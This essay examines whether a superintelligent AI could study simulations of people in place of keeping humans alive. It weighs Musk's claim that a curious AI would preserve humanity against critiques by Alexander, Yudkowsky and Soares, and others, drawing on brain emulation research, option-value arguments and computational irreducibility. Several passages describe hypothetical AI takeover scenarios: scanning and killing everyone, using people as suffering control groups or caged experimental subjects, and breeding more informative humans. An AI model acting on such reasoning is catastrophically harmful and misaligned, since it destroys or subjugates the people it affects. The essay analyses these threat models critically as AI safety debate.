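# Could a digital intelligence simulate human possibilities instead of keeping people alive?

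## The question and its parts

Simulating a human being means running a model of that person, or of some part of that person, on a computer. In debates about advanced AI, some people, including Elon Musk, make the argument from interest: they expect a very capable AI to preserve humanity because humans are interesting or informative. Critics reply with the simulation objection, which is that such an AI could scan or model people and study the models, so it would not need living people. These critics assume that simulated people can stand in for living ones, but whether simulations can do so depends on what they are meant to replace.

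An AI holds a detailed scan of every living person. Its goal is to find out what humans could become, including what they would write, build and believe if they lived for a thousand years or grew up under laws that nobody has tried. It can either keep the people alive and watch them or let them die and run the scans, but it doesn't have enough energy and hardware to do both. One of the scans is of Ines, a forty-one-year-old schoolteacher with a half-written novel in a drawer.

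(The case assumes a gentler scanner than any that exists. Mapping a brain down to its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, now means fixing it chemically after death and slicing it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain.)

Four questions bear on the AI's choice. Would the simulation yield the same knowledge, so that the simulated Ines finishes the book the living Ines would have finished, or at least one she might have? Would anyone in the simulation be conscious? Would the woman in it be Ines, or somebody new who seems to remember Ines's life? Would anything of value be lost?

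The parts of the question can have different answers. Suppose the program produces the novel word for word but contains nothing that feels. The AI has what it wanted, but Ines is dead and nobody has taken her place. Or suppose the simulated woman is as conscious as Ines was, but is a new person with inherited memories. The AI still has its novel, and somebody now exists who can enjoy having written it, but for Ines the plan amounts to dying and leaving a twin. The plan can also fail for the AI. If the scan missed some chemistry that governs how moods settle over decades, the simulation might contain conscious people whose lives gradually diverge from any that living humans would have led. They would be poor evidence about humanity, and they might be miserable.

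A simulation can therefore serve the AI's purpose without serving the people's. Some of the questions depend on one another. For example, it is hard to see how Ines could survive in a program that has no experience at all. But answering yes to the question about knowledge does not settle the other three.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) made similar distinctions in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. They put three separate achievements at the top of their scale of success. A computer model of a brain might fill a person's social role, in the limiting case so well that people who knew the person could not tell its answers from the person's. It might produce the same kind of subjective mental states as the original brain. Or it might count as a continuation of the original person that the person has a selfish reason to care about. They thought it "not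 obvious how these criteria relate to one another", and then concentrated on lower, more measurable targets.

Engineers have good reason to set aside questions about consciousness and personal identity. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview with a neuroscientist in the field, the interviewer adopts the social-role standard expressly to do so. But anyone who takes "an AI could simulate us" in this engineering sense and concludes that nothing would be lost has skipped those questions.

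Two of those questions need some vocabulary from philosophy. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or dread a phone call. A system might describe either experience fluently while feeling nothing. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states are causally organised, whatever the system is made of, so a computer with the right organisation would have a mind. Biological naturalists disagree, holding that consciousness depends on properties of living or biological systems that running a program does not supply.

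Numerical identity means being the same individual, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two copies of a paperback from one print run are alike in every way a reader cares about, but they are two books. Whether the simulated Ines is Ines is a question about numerical identity, so resemblance alone does not answer it. Under some theories of identity, the answer depends on the continued life of the body, and under others it depends on chains of memory and character.

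### Four levels of simulation

Much also depends on what kind of simulation the AI runs. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation in the narrow sense, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results. They give a mathematical version. Let a system have a state $x$ that changes from one moment to the next under a rule $f$, given inputs $I$, and let it produce outputs $O$ by a rule $g$:

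$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with its own rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if $F$ is the same rule as $f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two systems behave differently, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard for brains, that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise. By that standard, the simulated Ines only has to write a novel that Ines could have written, even if it isn't the one she would have written. That might be enough for an AI that studies possibilities.

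The coarsest level of simulation is a statistical model of behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, which introduced the model Centaur, attempts to model human cognition in general, whereas earlier theories each covered one kind of task. Such a model needs records of what many people did in many situations. It includes Ines only as one more member of the population, and it leaves out what happens in a brain when somebody decides. Some versions of the simulation objection require only this kind of model. *AI Needs Us?*, an essay defending the argument from interest, considers the reply that an AI could make do with coarse models and statistical proxies. It answers that these work for routine matters but miss the rare events and outliers that often determine how complex systems behave.

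A model of one individual draws on that person's own records. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, gave a language model each person's transcript and survey answers, and had it imitate that person. The imitations matched 72.8% of the participants' answers on a standard social survey, close to the 79.5% that the participants themselves matched when they retook it two weeks later. The personal material did not improve predictions of what people did in economic games played for real money.

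The average transcript ran to about 6,500 words and omitted anything the person never said. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this problem with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, the model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would find a trace of the memory or report that there was none. They attribute this to a bottleneck, because a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine what the writer's brain was like. They also expect such a model to fail in situations unlike those in its source. This matters a good deal for the AI in the case, which is interested only in lives that nobody has led.

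Both of these are behavioural models, which predict what people say or do without reproducing how brains work. A brain emulation reproduces the brain's causal workings closely enough for the behaviour to follow from them, and it needs far more data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an image of one human brain, fine enough to trace its wiring, would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). For everyone alive, that comes to more than sixteen billion zettabytes before compression. The largest piece of human brain imaged at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole.

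An emulation also needs more than the wiring. Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a map of the fruit fly's neurons omits how strongly each synapse acts, how long its signal takes, and each cell's electrical properties. One well-known model of the fly brain fills these gaps by giving every neuron the same settings and scaling every connection by a single constant, which its makers found by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems built on this model for what it announced as a complete fly brain driving a virtual body. Mineault, writing about later fly demonstrations, says nobody has uploaded a fly.

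Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that a human emulation would need a level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. The guess relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that details below some size make no difference to what happens above it. Computers have this property because their logic does not depend on the exact currents in their circuits, but turbulent fluids lack it. If brains also lacked it, whole brain emulation would be infeasible, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. An emulation therefore leaves out everything below the chosen scale, and usually most of the body, on the assumption that neither matters much.

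A copy of brain, body and surroundings at the level of physics would drop those assumptions. It would need the position and state of every molecule, perhaps every particle, within some boundary, and would leave out only the world beyond it. Nobody has done this for anything alive. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest, modelling in space and time the full life cycle of a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes. The 105-minute cycle took six days to compute, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, even though the model averaged over the motions of molecules and did not follow atoms. Simulating a human being at the lowest level may never be possible, and Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that the main obstacle there is quantum limits on scanning,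 more than computing power. Importantly for Ines, they also concede that a perfect material copy of a brain would seem to meet all of their criteria, with the possible exception of personal identity.

### Whose lives the AI would run

The AI in the case wants the range of characters, lives, cultures and works that humans could produce, which can be called human possibility space. Actual history is one part of this space. Scans of living people give the AI a few billion starting points, and it might also want others.

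A digital intelligence could try to bring back the dead from their records. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) include such "resurrection" simulations in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, a speculative catalogue of the simulations an advanced civilisation might run. They suggest filling gaps in the records with random noise. *InterviewSim* (2026) is a related but more modest framework for imitating real people from their published interviews. The result may closely resemble its subject, but a person or program will have invented whatever the records don't cover.

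The AI could also invent people who never lived. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a small virtual town, Smallville, whose invented residents remember what happens to them, form relationships and coordinate plans. The researchers ran the town for two game days and then had 100 human judges compare the characters' answers in interviews. They were aiming for believable behaviour, which is a weaker standard than possible behaviour, since readers find many fictional characters believable who could never have existed. Turchin and colleagues distinguish between simulations of past civilisations, simulations of possible ones, and fantasies. An AI that relied on invented people would need some independent way to tell the possible from the fantastic, and its evidence for that would ultimately have to come from real humans.

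The four questions apply differently to these groups. Nobody's survival is at stake in an invented person, though that person might be conscious and might suffer. Survival is the most pressing question for a scanned person, who could lose her life. It is less clear how the question applies to a person rebuilt from records, because the original is already dead and the copy is partly guesswork. In every case, it is uncertain whether the simulated person would be conscious. Turchin and colleagues allow that some simulated people might have no experience at all, like background characters in a video game.

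### What evidence can reach

Mathematics and experiments mainly help with the question of knowledge. A proof can show that some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn their outcome is to run every step. Comparing models with living people can show how accurate the models' predictions are and where they fail. Neither method can show whether a model is conscious, even if it gives every answer Ines would give.

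Brain emulation bears on knowledge too, and indirectly on consciousness. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on internal organisation, and engineering can show whether a machine has reproduced that organisation. Sandberg and Bostrom go further and think that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that different physical materials can support the same mental states. A biological naturalist would question whether apparent success shows that the machine has mental states at all.

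No measurement can settle the question of survival, because none will distinguish Ines from a perfect duplicate who shares her memories. Philosophers instead test theories of identity against imagined cases, and the results are only as good as people's judgements about those cases. Surveys can record those judgements and show what people might consent to, which is worth knowing before anyone acts on their behalf, but a majority can be wrong about whether a copy is conscious. Ethical argument depends on answers from the other inquiries. Ethicists can use it to assess how much Ines's death would matter if the simulated woman is somebody else, but not to determine whether she is.

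## Whether a curious machine would need living people

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since about 1990 on artificial curiosity, designing programs that earn an internal reward when they find a simpler description of what they have observed. According to two critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would end up loving humans because they are so good at simplifying. Their summary appears in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

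In 2012 Tim Tyler, a writer on machine intelligence, predicted that a broad range of superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, would study their own origins intensely, because this would help them anticipate the aliens they might one day meet. He expected humans to survive as objects of study. His argument did not require the AI to enjoy anything, and he applied it even to an AI that wanted only to make gold atoms, though he did not claim it for every superintelligence. He also expected these AIs to run simulations of history, which invites the objection that they could study simulated people instead of living ones.

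Elon Musk gave the argument its best-known form in July 2023, soon after founding the company xAI. He said the safest AI would be maximally curious and truth-seeking, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He explained his reasoning further in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*. Anyone trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go, he said, so an AI with that mission would want to watch. In his view, eliminating people would free up material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all alike, and "you would then lose the information associated with humanity".

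Musk offered a different reason in an interview for Tablet magazine's podcast *God Coded*, released on 1 December 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of selected parts, he said that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans cope well with conditions on Earth, so humans should remain as its last safeguard. Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026) reports that, when discussing why aliens have not made contact, he said humans might be too primitive to interest more advanced forms of life. He suggested other explanations too, but if this one is plausible, a superintelligence might also find humans uninteresting, which would weaken his earlier argument.

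Put as premises, the argument from interest runs roughly like this:

1. The AI wants to understand the universe, or needs to understand it to get whatever else it wants.
2. Humans are an unusually rich subject.
3. The AI can learn what humans have to teach only while living humans exist.
4. What it learns from them is worth more to it than anything else it could do with the same matter and energy.
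5. Studying humans means leaving them alive, healthy and free.

These premises imply that the AI will preserve humanity in the sense that people care about. Musk has mostly argued that a well-designed AI would be curious and that humans would interest it. He told Patel that he was describing probabilities and that an AI might not keep to its mission.

### Whether the AI would be curious

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that anyone could build a curious AI on purpose. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he explains that developers shape an AI by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour. If they reward whatever looks curious, the AI might find lost Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune, but many different goals would lead it to do the same things. A powerful AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system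 might destroy the solar system, since it could know everything about an empty one. An AI that was curious about things that already exist might forbid people to have children. One that learned to value complexity in a technical sense might prefer random noise to humans.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, finds a similar gap in Musk's wording. He points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that if an AI has to work out where humanity will go, the easiest answer to establish is "nowhere". An AI can make its predictions come true by making the world more predictable, and living people are hard to predict. This is a serious problem for any design that rewards an AI for certainty. Rewarding the process of discovery instead would avoid the problem, but would give the AI a reason to move on once discoveries about humans became rare.

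An AI may also learn a great deal without being curious in the human sense. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a chess program, which wins without feeling any drive to win. They expect a superintelligence to test hypotheses and learn about the world without fascination. This objection doesn't apply to Tyler's version, in which the AI studies humans only because the results are useful. But that AI would stop studying humans once the results no longer helped it make gold.

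### More interesting than what?

Musk usually compares humans with rocks, saying that Mars is boring and Earth is much more interesting. But an AI able to rearrange matter would have options besides humans and rocks. Patel asked him whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms, or even as interesting as what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that understanding needs scope as well as scale, meaning many types of mind, and that a few more identical robots would add little. Mowshowitz answers that an AI that cares about variety can build robots that differ from one another. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about advice. They argue that if diverse perspectives help a superintelligence, it can design artificial minds that are more varied than humanity and need fewer resources to run.

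Their fullest argument concerns symmetry, which they chose because it sounds less noble than truth or beauty. An AI that cared about symmetry could arrange the atoms of a human body more symmetrically than they are now, and it could turn human cities into factories that made symmetrical objects faster than people do. So it might not spare humans just because their left and right sides match and they manufacture vast numbers of symmetrical car wheels.

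Suppose the AI has some peculiar idea of symmetry on which humans rank very highly. The people alive now would still not be the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI could clone the most symmetrical person it found, or engineer better ones. It would also have no reason to let them walk around, because it could fit in more of them by packing them tightly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to what happened to chickens. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat bred birds that laid faster and grew bigger, until some could no longer walk under the weight of their own breasts, and kept them in whatever conditions made production cheapest. Chickens that live better do so because some people care about them. Farm animals may eventually be replaced altogether, since companies are now trying to make beef without cows.

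Yudkowsky and Soares say that all of this applies equally to an AI that values truth, but the step about clones transfers less easily. A thousand clones of one very symmetrical person contain a thousand times as much symmetry, whereas an AI learns nothing from a second copy of a fact. A curious AI would therefore have some reason to keep varied people, and to prefer the unusual ones. It might also want to know what actually happened on Earth, which it could not learn by studying an invented species instead of humans.

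The rest of the argument still applies. The AI could breed or engineer people to be more informative, and keep them wherever observing them took the fewest resources. An interest in what actually happened would also give it a reason to gather evidence about the past, but it could get most of that evidence from records, bodies and memories without anyone needing to go on living.

### Scanning people and running the copies

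Alexander questions whether leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. He suggests that an AI might do better to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then simulate humans in various contrived situations. He says it would use crude simulations if they took fewer resources. His example is the computer game SimCity, whose citizens have little more than preferences about traffic. He doesn't know whether the simulated people would be conscious, and adds that the AI wouldn't care.

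He then predicts the whole course of events. The AI scans everyone and vaporises the originals as unnecessary and inconvenient. It runs many low-fidelity simulations from the scans, with perhaps a few better ones, to learn the general principles of intelligent life. After that it simulates a trillion entities that merely resemble intelligent life. Eventually it loses interest in the whole subject and takes the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. (In his telling, a congress of superintelligent AIs cancels the accelerator halfway through.)

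The resources this plan needs depend on what the AI wants to know. An AI that wants only general principles may not need much detail about anybody, and could discard most of what makes Ines different from her neighbours. The AI that scanned Ines wants the whole of human possibility space, and simple simulations will not satisfy it, because a citizen of SimCity will never write a novel. If an AI has only a shallow interest in people, it will finish with them sooner. Neither AI clearly needs living people, because the one with the rich interest can run better simulations, provided that it can build them and has enough computing power to run them.

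Studying living people also shows an AI only one history. If it wonders how Ines would have turned out as a chemist, or what would have followed if printing had come a thousand years earlier, it cannot rerun the past to find out. With a good enough simulation, it can change one condition at a time and repeat the run as often as it likes. An AI that studies possibilities therefore has a reason to simulate them even if it keeps everyone alive.

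Such an AI might end up with far more simulated humans than there have ever been living ones, and some philosophers suspect that this has already happened. Nick Bostrom raised the possibility in a well-known 2003 paper on whether we live in a simulation. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz (2013) answered David Chalmers's argument that machines will keep building more intelligent machines until they far surpass humans. Prinz argued that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, superintelligence would already exist and we would be doomed, but he thought the reasoning was faulty.

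Musk takes seriously the idea that we live in a simulation, but his account of it undercuts his hope that a curious AI would keep people alive because they are interesting. He told Patel that if we live in one, whoever runs it will keep it running only while we stay interesting, because people stop simulations that go in a boring direction. Being interesting, then, protects a world only for as long as the interest lasts, and it is hard to see why living people would be any safer with a curious AI that had the power to end their world.

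Even an AI that stayed curious about people might not treat them kindly. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. He imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. He adds that scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but once they had found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

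### Reasons to keep the originals

James Miller, Olle Häggström and two colleagues offer a reply in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023), an open letter to a future AI that they assume neither loves nor hates humans. They argue that the AI will know much more later than it does now, so it may discover a use for humans that it cannot yet foresee. If it has killed them by then, it will have to bring them back, which may take more resources than keeping them alive would have. Economists call the benefit of leaving a choice open its option value. Turchin (2017) had earlier written a similar letter, *Message to Any Future AI*, arguing that exterminating humanity would not serve an AI's interests.

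Scanning changes the calculation, and a simple model shows how. Let $K$ be the cost of keeping people alive and $S$ the cost of storing their scans. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI later wants people back, and $R$ the cost of recreating them from the scans. Finally, let $q$ be the chance that the scans turn out to lack something the AI needs, and $L$ what it loses in that case. Keeping people is the cheaper policy when

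$$K < S + p\,[(1-q)R + qL].$$

Suppose that $K$ is 100, $S$ is 1, $p$ is 5%, $R$ is 200 and $L$ is 10,000. If the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that its scans are inadequate, the right-hand side is 60, and it lets people die. If it puts the chance at 25%, the right-hand side is 133.5, and it keeps them alive. The numbers are invented, but they show why option value alone cannot determine whether the AI keeps people alive. The more it trusts its scans, the less it gains by keeping the originals. Miller and his co-authors seem to recognise this, because they ask an AI that is determined to kill everyone to make sure first that it can bring them back, but an AI with good scans would think it had already done so.

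The AI's uncertainty will also shrink. One commenter replied to the letter as an AI that cares only about making squiggles. This AI would probably keep humans in some form for now, since doing so takes few resources and they might help in some way it had not thought of. But its top priority would be to work out the best strategy, and once it had, it would no longer have uncertainty as a reason to keep them. Option value is a good reason for the AI to wait before doing something it can't undo, but it supports keeping people permanently only if the AI never becomes confident that it can do without them.

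Miller and his co-authors make another argument, which scans do not weaken. They say that humans would trust an AI less if it had killed and then resurrected them, and that aliens might be able to tell whether the humans they met were survivors or recent re-creations. An AI's reputation depends on what it did, so even a perfect copy could not replace the original in this respect. The argument assumes that someone else is watching and that the AI wants their good opinion, but there may be no one.

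The simulation objection is also weaker against Musk's remark about safeguards, in the December interview, than against his remarks about interest. If humans are there in case digital systems fail, simulated humans are useless, since they would fail along with the computers that run them. Living people can carry on without electricity. But an AI that wanted a backup could store hardened copies of itself on several planets. To prefer humans, it would have to believe that whatever destroyed all those copies would spare people, and that the survivors would build something it approved of.

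### Checking the simulation against the living

A simulation of people can drift away from how people behave. This gives the AI a reason to keep living people, because it can compare their choices with the simulation's predictions and correct the simulation. The open letter *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* similarly argues that humans may detect blind spots that even a superintelligence would miss. But its title is a plea on behalf of humans who are already simulated, which suggests that the argument does little to protect living people in particular.

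An AI would need to check its simulations against living people, but only a sample of them, and perhaps only for a limited time. Park and colleagues used about a thousand people to test their imitations of individual Americans. An AI might use a million, which would still be about one person in eight thousand. It could also test its model on the past, by hiding part of the historical record from the model and seeing whether the model reproduces it. After enough successful tests, it might reasonably stop. One human generation of testing might be enough, and that is a very short time for a machine that expects to last for millions of years.

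The other limit is that the AI already has plenty of evidence about how schoolteachers behave in ordinary towns, so its doubts will be about lives nobody has led, such as a thousand-year life or a childhood under untried laws. To check its predictions about such lives against living people, it would have to put them in those conditions and wait, which would make them experimental subjects. Ines would be alive, but the AI would have chosen her laws, and possibly her lifespan, to fill a gap in its data.

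### A low price and an endless subject

Miller and his co-authors also argue that sparing humanity would take almost none of an AI's resources, and Musk's point about the extra robots is similar. Musk told Patel that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI could leave Earth its sunlight and still harvest all the rest. Living humans would only have to be more informative than whatever the AI would otherwise do with that small share of energy, not more informative than its average project, and any research programme on that scale probably has some poor projects.

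This is a better argument than the comparison with rocks, but it has two weaknesses. First, an AI begins with far less than a star. While it is still confined to Earth, the land, power and materials that people use may be a large share of everything within its reach, and this may be when it decides what to do about people. The AI that scanned Ines was in this position. Second, an AI that has scanned everyone is choosing between keeping living people as well as the scans and having the scans plus a little more energy. If it is purely curious, it has no reason to give up even one part in two billion unless living people can teach it something that the scans can't.

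Defenders of the argument sometimes add that humanity is too deep a subject ever to exhaust. Even if that is true, the AI would have reason to keep studying humans only as long as this taught it more than other uses of the same resources. Suppose that after spending $r$ units of resources on humans the AI has gained $\ln(1+r)$ units of knowledge. That quantity grows without limit, so there is always more to learn, but each further unit of resources adds only about $1/(1+r)$. If some other subject steadily yields 0.01 per unit, the AI should switch to it after spending 99 units on humans and never return.

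In this example the AI spends the first 99 units on humans, because at the start they teach it more than anything else would. If returns behave like this, a curious AI would study humans seriously for a time. How long depends partly on whether it could find out what people will do faster than by letting them do it.

### Some people, some records or everyone

People who say that an AI would "preserve humanity" can mean very different things. An AI that wants knowledge might be content with records. In the December interview Musk urged humans to back up their knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, and an AI could inherit such an archive after humans went extinct. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values history and keeps human brains in amber, or a digital file of how people's atoms were once arranged. In the most plausible story they can think of in which humans go on living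 after such an AI takes over, it sells a copy of its records to distant aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard this as a happy ending, though the digital humans could debate whether it was true that everyone died.

The need to check simulations might justify keeping some humans alive. But a breeding population of a few thousand would be enough for that, and more than 99.99% of people would still be dead. The survivors' lives might not be good either. Another commenter on the letter to superintelligence worried that such appeals replace the risk of extinction with the risk of lasting suffering, because none of them gives an AI a reason to maintain lives worth living.

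One decent argument that a curious AI would leave people free is that interference would spoil its evidence of what humans do of their own accord. People who study wild chimpanzees try not to disturb them for the same reason. Musk used this comparison in December, when he said that human wars might look to a superintelligence like fights between troops of chimpanzees, which we watch and record. In February he had mentioned protected areas for chimpanzees as proof that a stronger species can spare a weaker one. But chimpanzees have protected areas largely because some people care about them, and the species has still lost much of its forest to people who wanted the land. Scientific curiosity also justifies only as much freedom as the study needs. A walled valley whose inhabitants believed they were free would be enough, and the AI could use other people for experiments that require interference.

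Keeping everyone alive and free requires much more of an AI than any of this. It would have to keep feeding and sheltering billions of people after it had learned what it wanted from them, including those whose lives closely resemble their neighbours', and it would have to let them be dull. It would have to leave Ines alone even if it could learn the most by burning her manuscript and watching her reaction.

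### When nobody knows what the AI wants

The discussion so far assumes that the AI is curious. Alexander thinks nobody can yet reliably give an AI a chosen goal, so in practice people may have to guess at its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could do countless things other than build a flourishing human civilisation, and that almost any preference it might have would be best satisfied by something other than humans. They allow that it isn't literally impossible for a superintelligence to value just what people need.

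How persuasive this argument is depends on how likely each goal seems. It would be very strong if an AI's goals were drawn at random from everything a mind could want. But developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people like, so AIs are more likely to care about people than a random draw would suggest. That concern might be distorted. An AI that half-cared about humans could treat them worse than one that ignored them, just as farmers who value chickens for their eggs have treated them worse than people with no use for them.

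In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), Miller tentatively put humanity's chances of survival at between ten and forty percent. He thought humanity's best hope was that even an AI without human values might see some practical benefit in keeping people alive and sharing a small part of the universe with them. The range is his personal judgement, and its width is reasonable given how little anyone knows about what such an AI would want.

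Even when an AI's goals are unknown, arguments about usefulness show that its indifference to people does not by itself imply that it will kill them at once. Almost any goal gives an ignorant agent some reason to avoid mistakes it can't reverse. These arguments can't show that this reason will outweigh the AI's other reasons, or that it will last. They are weakest on whether the AI would need living people, because a good enough scan of them would also keep its options open.

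If an AI's goal mentioned people directly, their survival would not have to depend on their usefulness. In the December interview, Musk recalled a proposal from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico to have an AI maximise the freedom of action of all humans. An AI with that goal would have a reason to keep Ines alive even if it had no interest in her novel, and to let her leave the novel in the drawer. Its designers would still have to decide whether a simulated Ines counts as a human. If she does, the AI might be able to satisfy the goal without keeping anyone alive.

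## What mathematics says about learning by simulation

Some defenders of the argument from interest say that humans are too complex to simulate, so an AI could learn about them only by watching them. *AI Needs Us?* supports this with ideas from mathematics and physics. It argues that a human life may be impossible to compress into a shorter description, and that human society may be a process whose outcome nobody can find without letting it run. Chaos may also make people unpredictable even to a superintelligence. These limits on what an AI can know are real, but they mostly apply to prediction, and the AI that scanned Ines can learn a great deal without predicting anybody.

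### How short a description can be

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer and $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ in bits, the complexity of a string $x$ is

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A million alternating 0s and 1s have very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. The first million digits of pi look random, but they also have low complexity, because a short program can compute them. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to describe most strings. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string.

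*AI Needs Us?* suggests that the shortest program for a person's life, including every moment and thought, might be as long as the life itself. Taken literally, this is unlikely, because Ines's mornings resemble one another and ordinary compression software would shorten a record of her life. Nobody could establish the shortest program's exact length, because no program can compute $K$ for every string. Even if the claim is true, an AI that holds a complete scan of Ines can run it without compressing it, just as anyone can copy a list of a million coin tosses without finding a pattern in it. Kolmogorov complexity limits how small the scan can be, which is a problem of storage.

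The complexity of one life may also be the wrong quantity for an AI that studies possibilities. A few lines of code can print every string of a thousand bits, although most of those strings are incompressible. A short program could print every possible book up to a given length, including every book Ines might write. The output would be useless, because the AI couldn't tell which books a human could have written. It needs the facts about brains and cultures that separate possible human lives from impossible ones. Billions of people share most of those facts, so describing the facts probably takes far less space than billions of biographies would.

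### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than going through its steps. He often illustrates this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all change together by a fixed rule. In the automaton called Rule 30, a cell looks at itself and its two neighbours. If the cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, it copies its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value. From a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, the first steps are:

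```
step 0          1
step 1        1 1 1
step 2      1 1 0 0 1
step 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

At step 1, for example, the middle cell and both its neighbours are 1, so at step 2 the middle cell becomes 0. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. In Rule 90, by contrast, a cell becomes 1 when its two neighbours differ and 0 when they match. Starting from a single 1, the pattern is always symmetrical, so the middle cell's neighbours always match and the middle cell is 0 at every later step. We can therefore tell that its billionth value is 0 without working out any rows.

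Irreducibility is hard to prove. In 2019, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether Rule 30's middle column has a shortcut. Computer scientists have proved that some computations have no substantial shortcut, but nobody has proved this of human society. *AI Needs Us?* claims only that society is likely to be irreducible. Some questions about people clearly do have shortcuts. For example, an actuary can estimate how many of a million forty-one-year-olds will die next year without tracking any of them individually.

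If the details of human lives are irreducible, the AI will have to run every step to learn them, but those steps don't have to happen in a living person. A computer, a person with a pencil and a line of schoolchildren raising their hands will all produce the same rows of Rule 30, and the computer will finish long before the children. *AI Needs Us?* cites Wolfram's claim that a predictor can't be more sophisticated than the system it predicts. That claim rules out predicting from a summary, but it allows a copy that is equally sophisticated and faster. If the AI could run the simulated Ines at a thousand times normal speed, it would get through her thousand-year life in a year without skipping any steps.

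Irreducibility is therefore a good argument against crude models, but it gives an AI little reason to keep people alive. *AI Needs Us?* adds that an accurate enough simulation would contain conscious beings, so switching it off would kill them. That may be a moral objection to simulating people, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't do it.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so by the same argument a curious AI would turn people into computers for calculating pi. The essay's author replied that a superintelligence would prefer more complex subjects. But a list of coin tosses has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a record of equal length about people, so the reply works only with a different measure of complexity that ranks people above noise.

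### Berry's billiard balls

Small differences in a chaotic system grow exponentially until they affect all of it. In *Chaos*, Crutchfield, Farmer and colleagues (1986) note that astronomers can predict eclipses thousands of years ahead, while forecasters still describe the weather in probabilities, even though the atmosphere obeys physical laws as strictly as the planets do.

*AI Needs Us?* illustrates chaos with a calculation that the physicist Michael Berry published in 1978. According to the essay, predicting a billiard ball's ninth collision requires including the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires including every elementary particle in the universe. The wording is close to a passage in Nassim Taleb's book *The Black Swan*, which Anecdote's *The billiard ball example* (2007) quotes. But Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*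 describes two calculations by Berry. In one, uncertainty about a single electron makes the paths of gas molecules unpredictable after about 60 collisions. In the other, the people around a billiard table make a ball's path unpredictable after six or seven collisions. Teaching notes hosted by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory also give about 60 collisions for air molecules disturbed by an electron at the edge of the universe.

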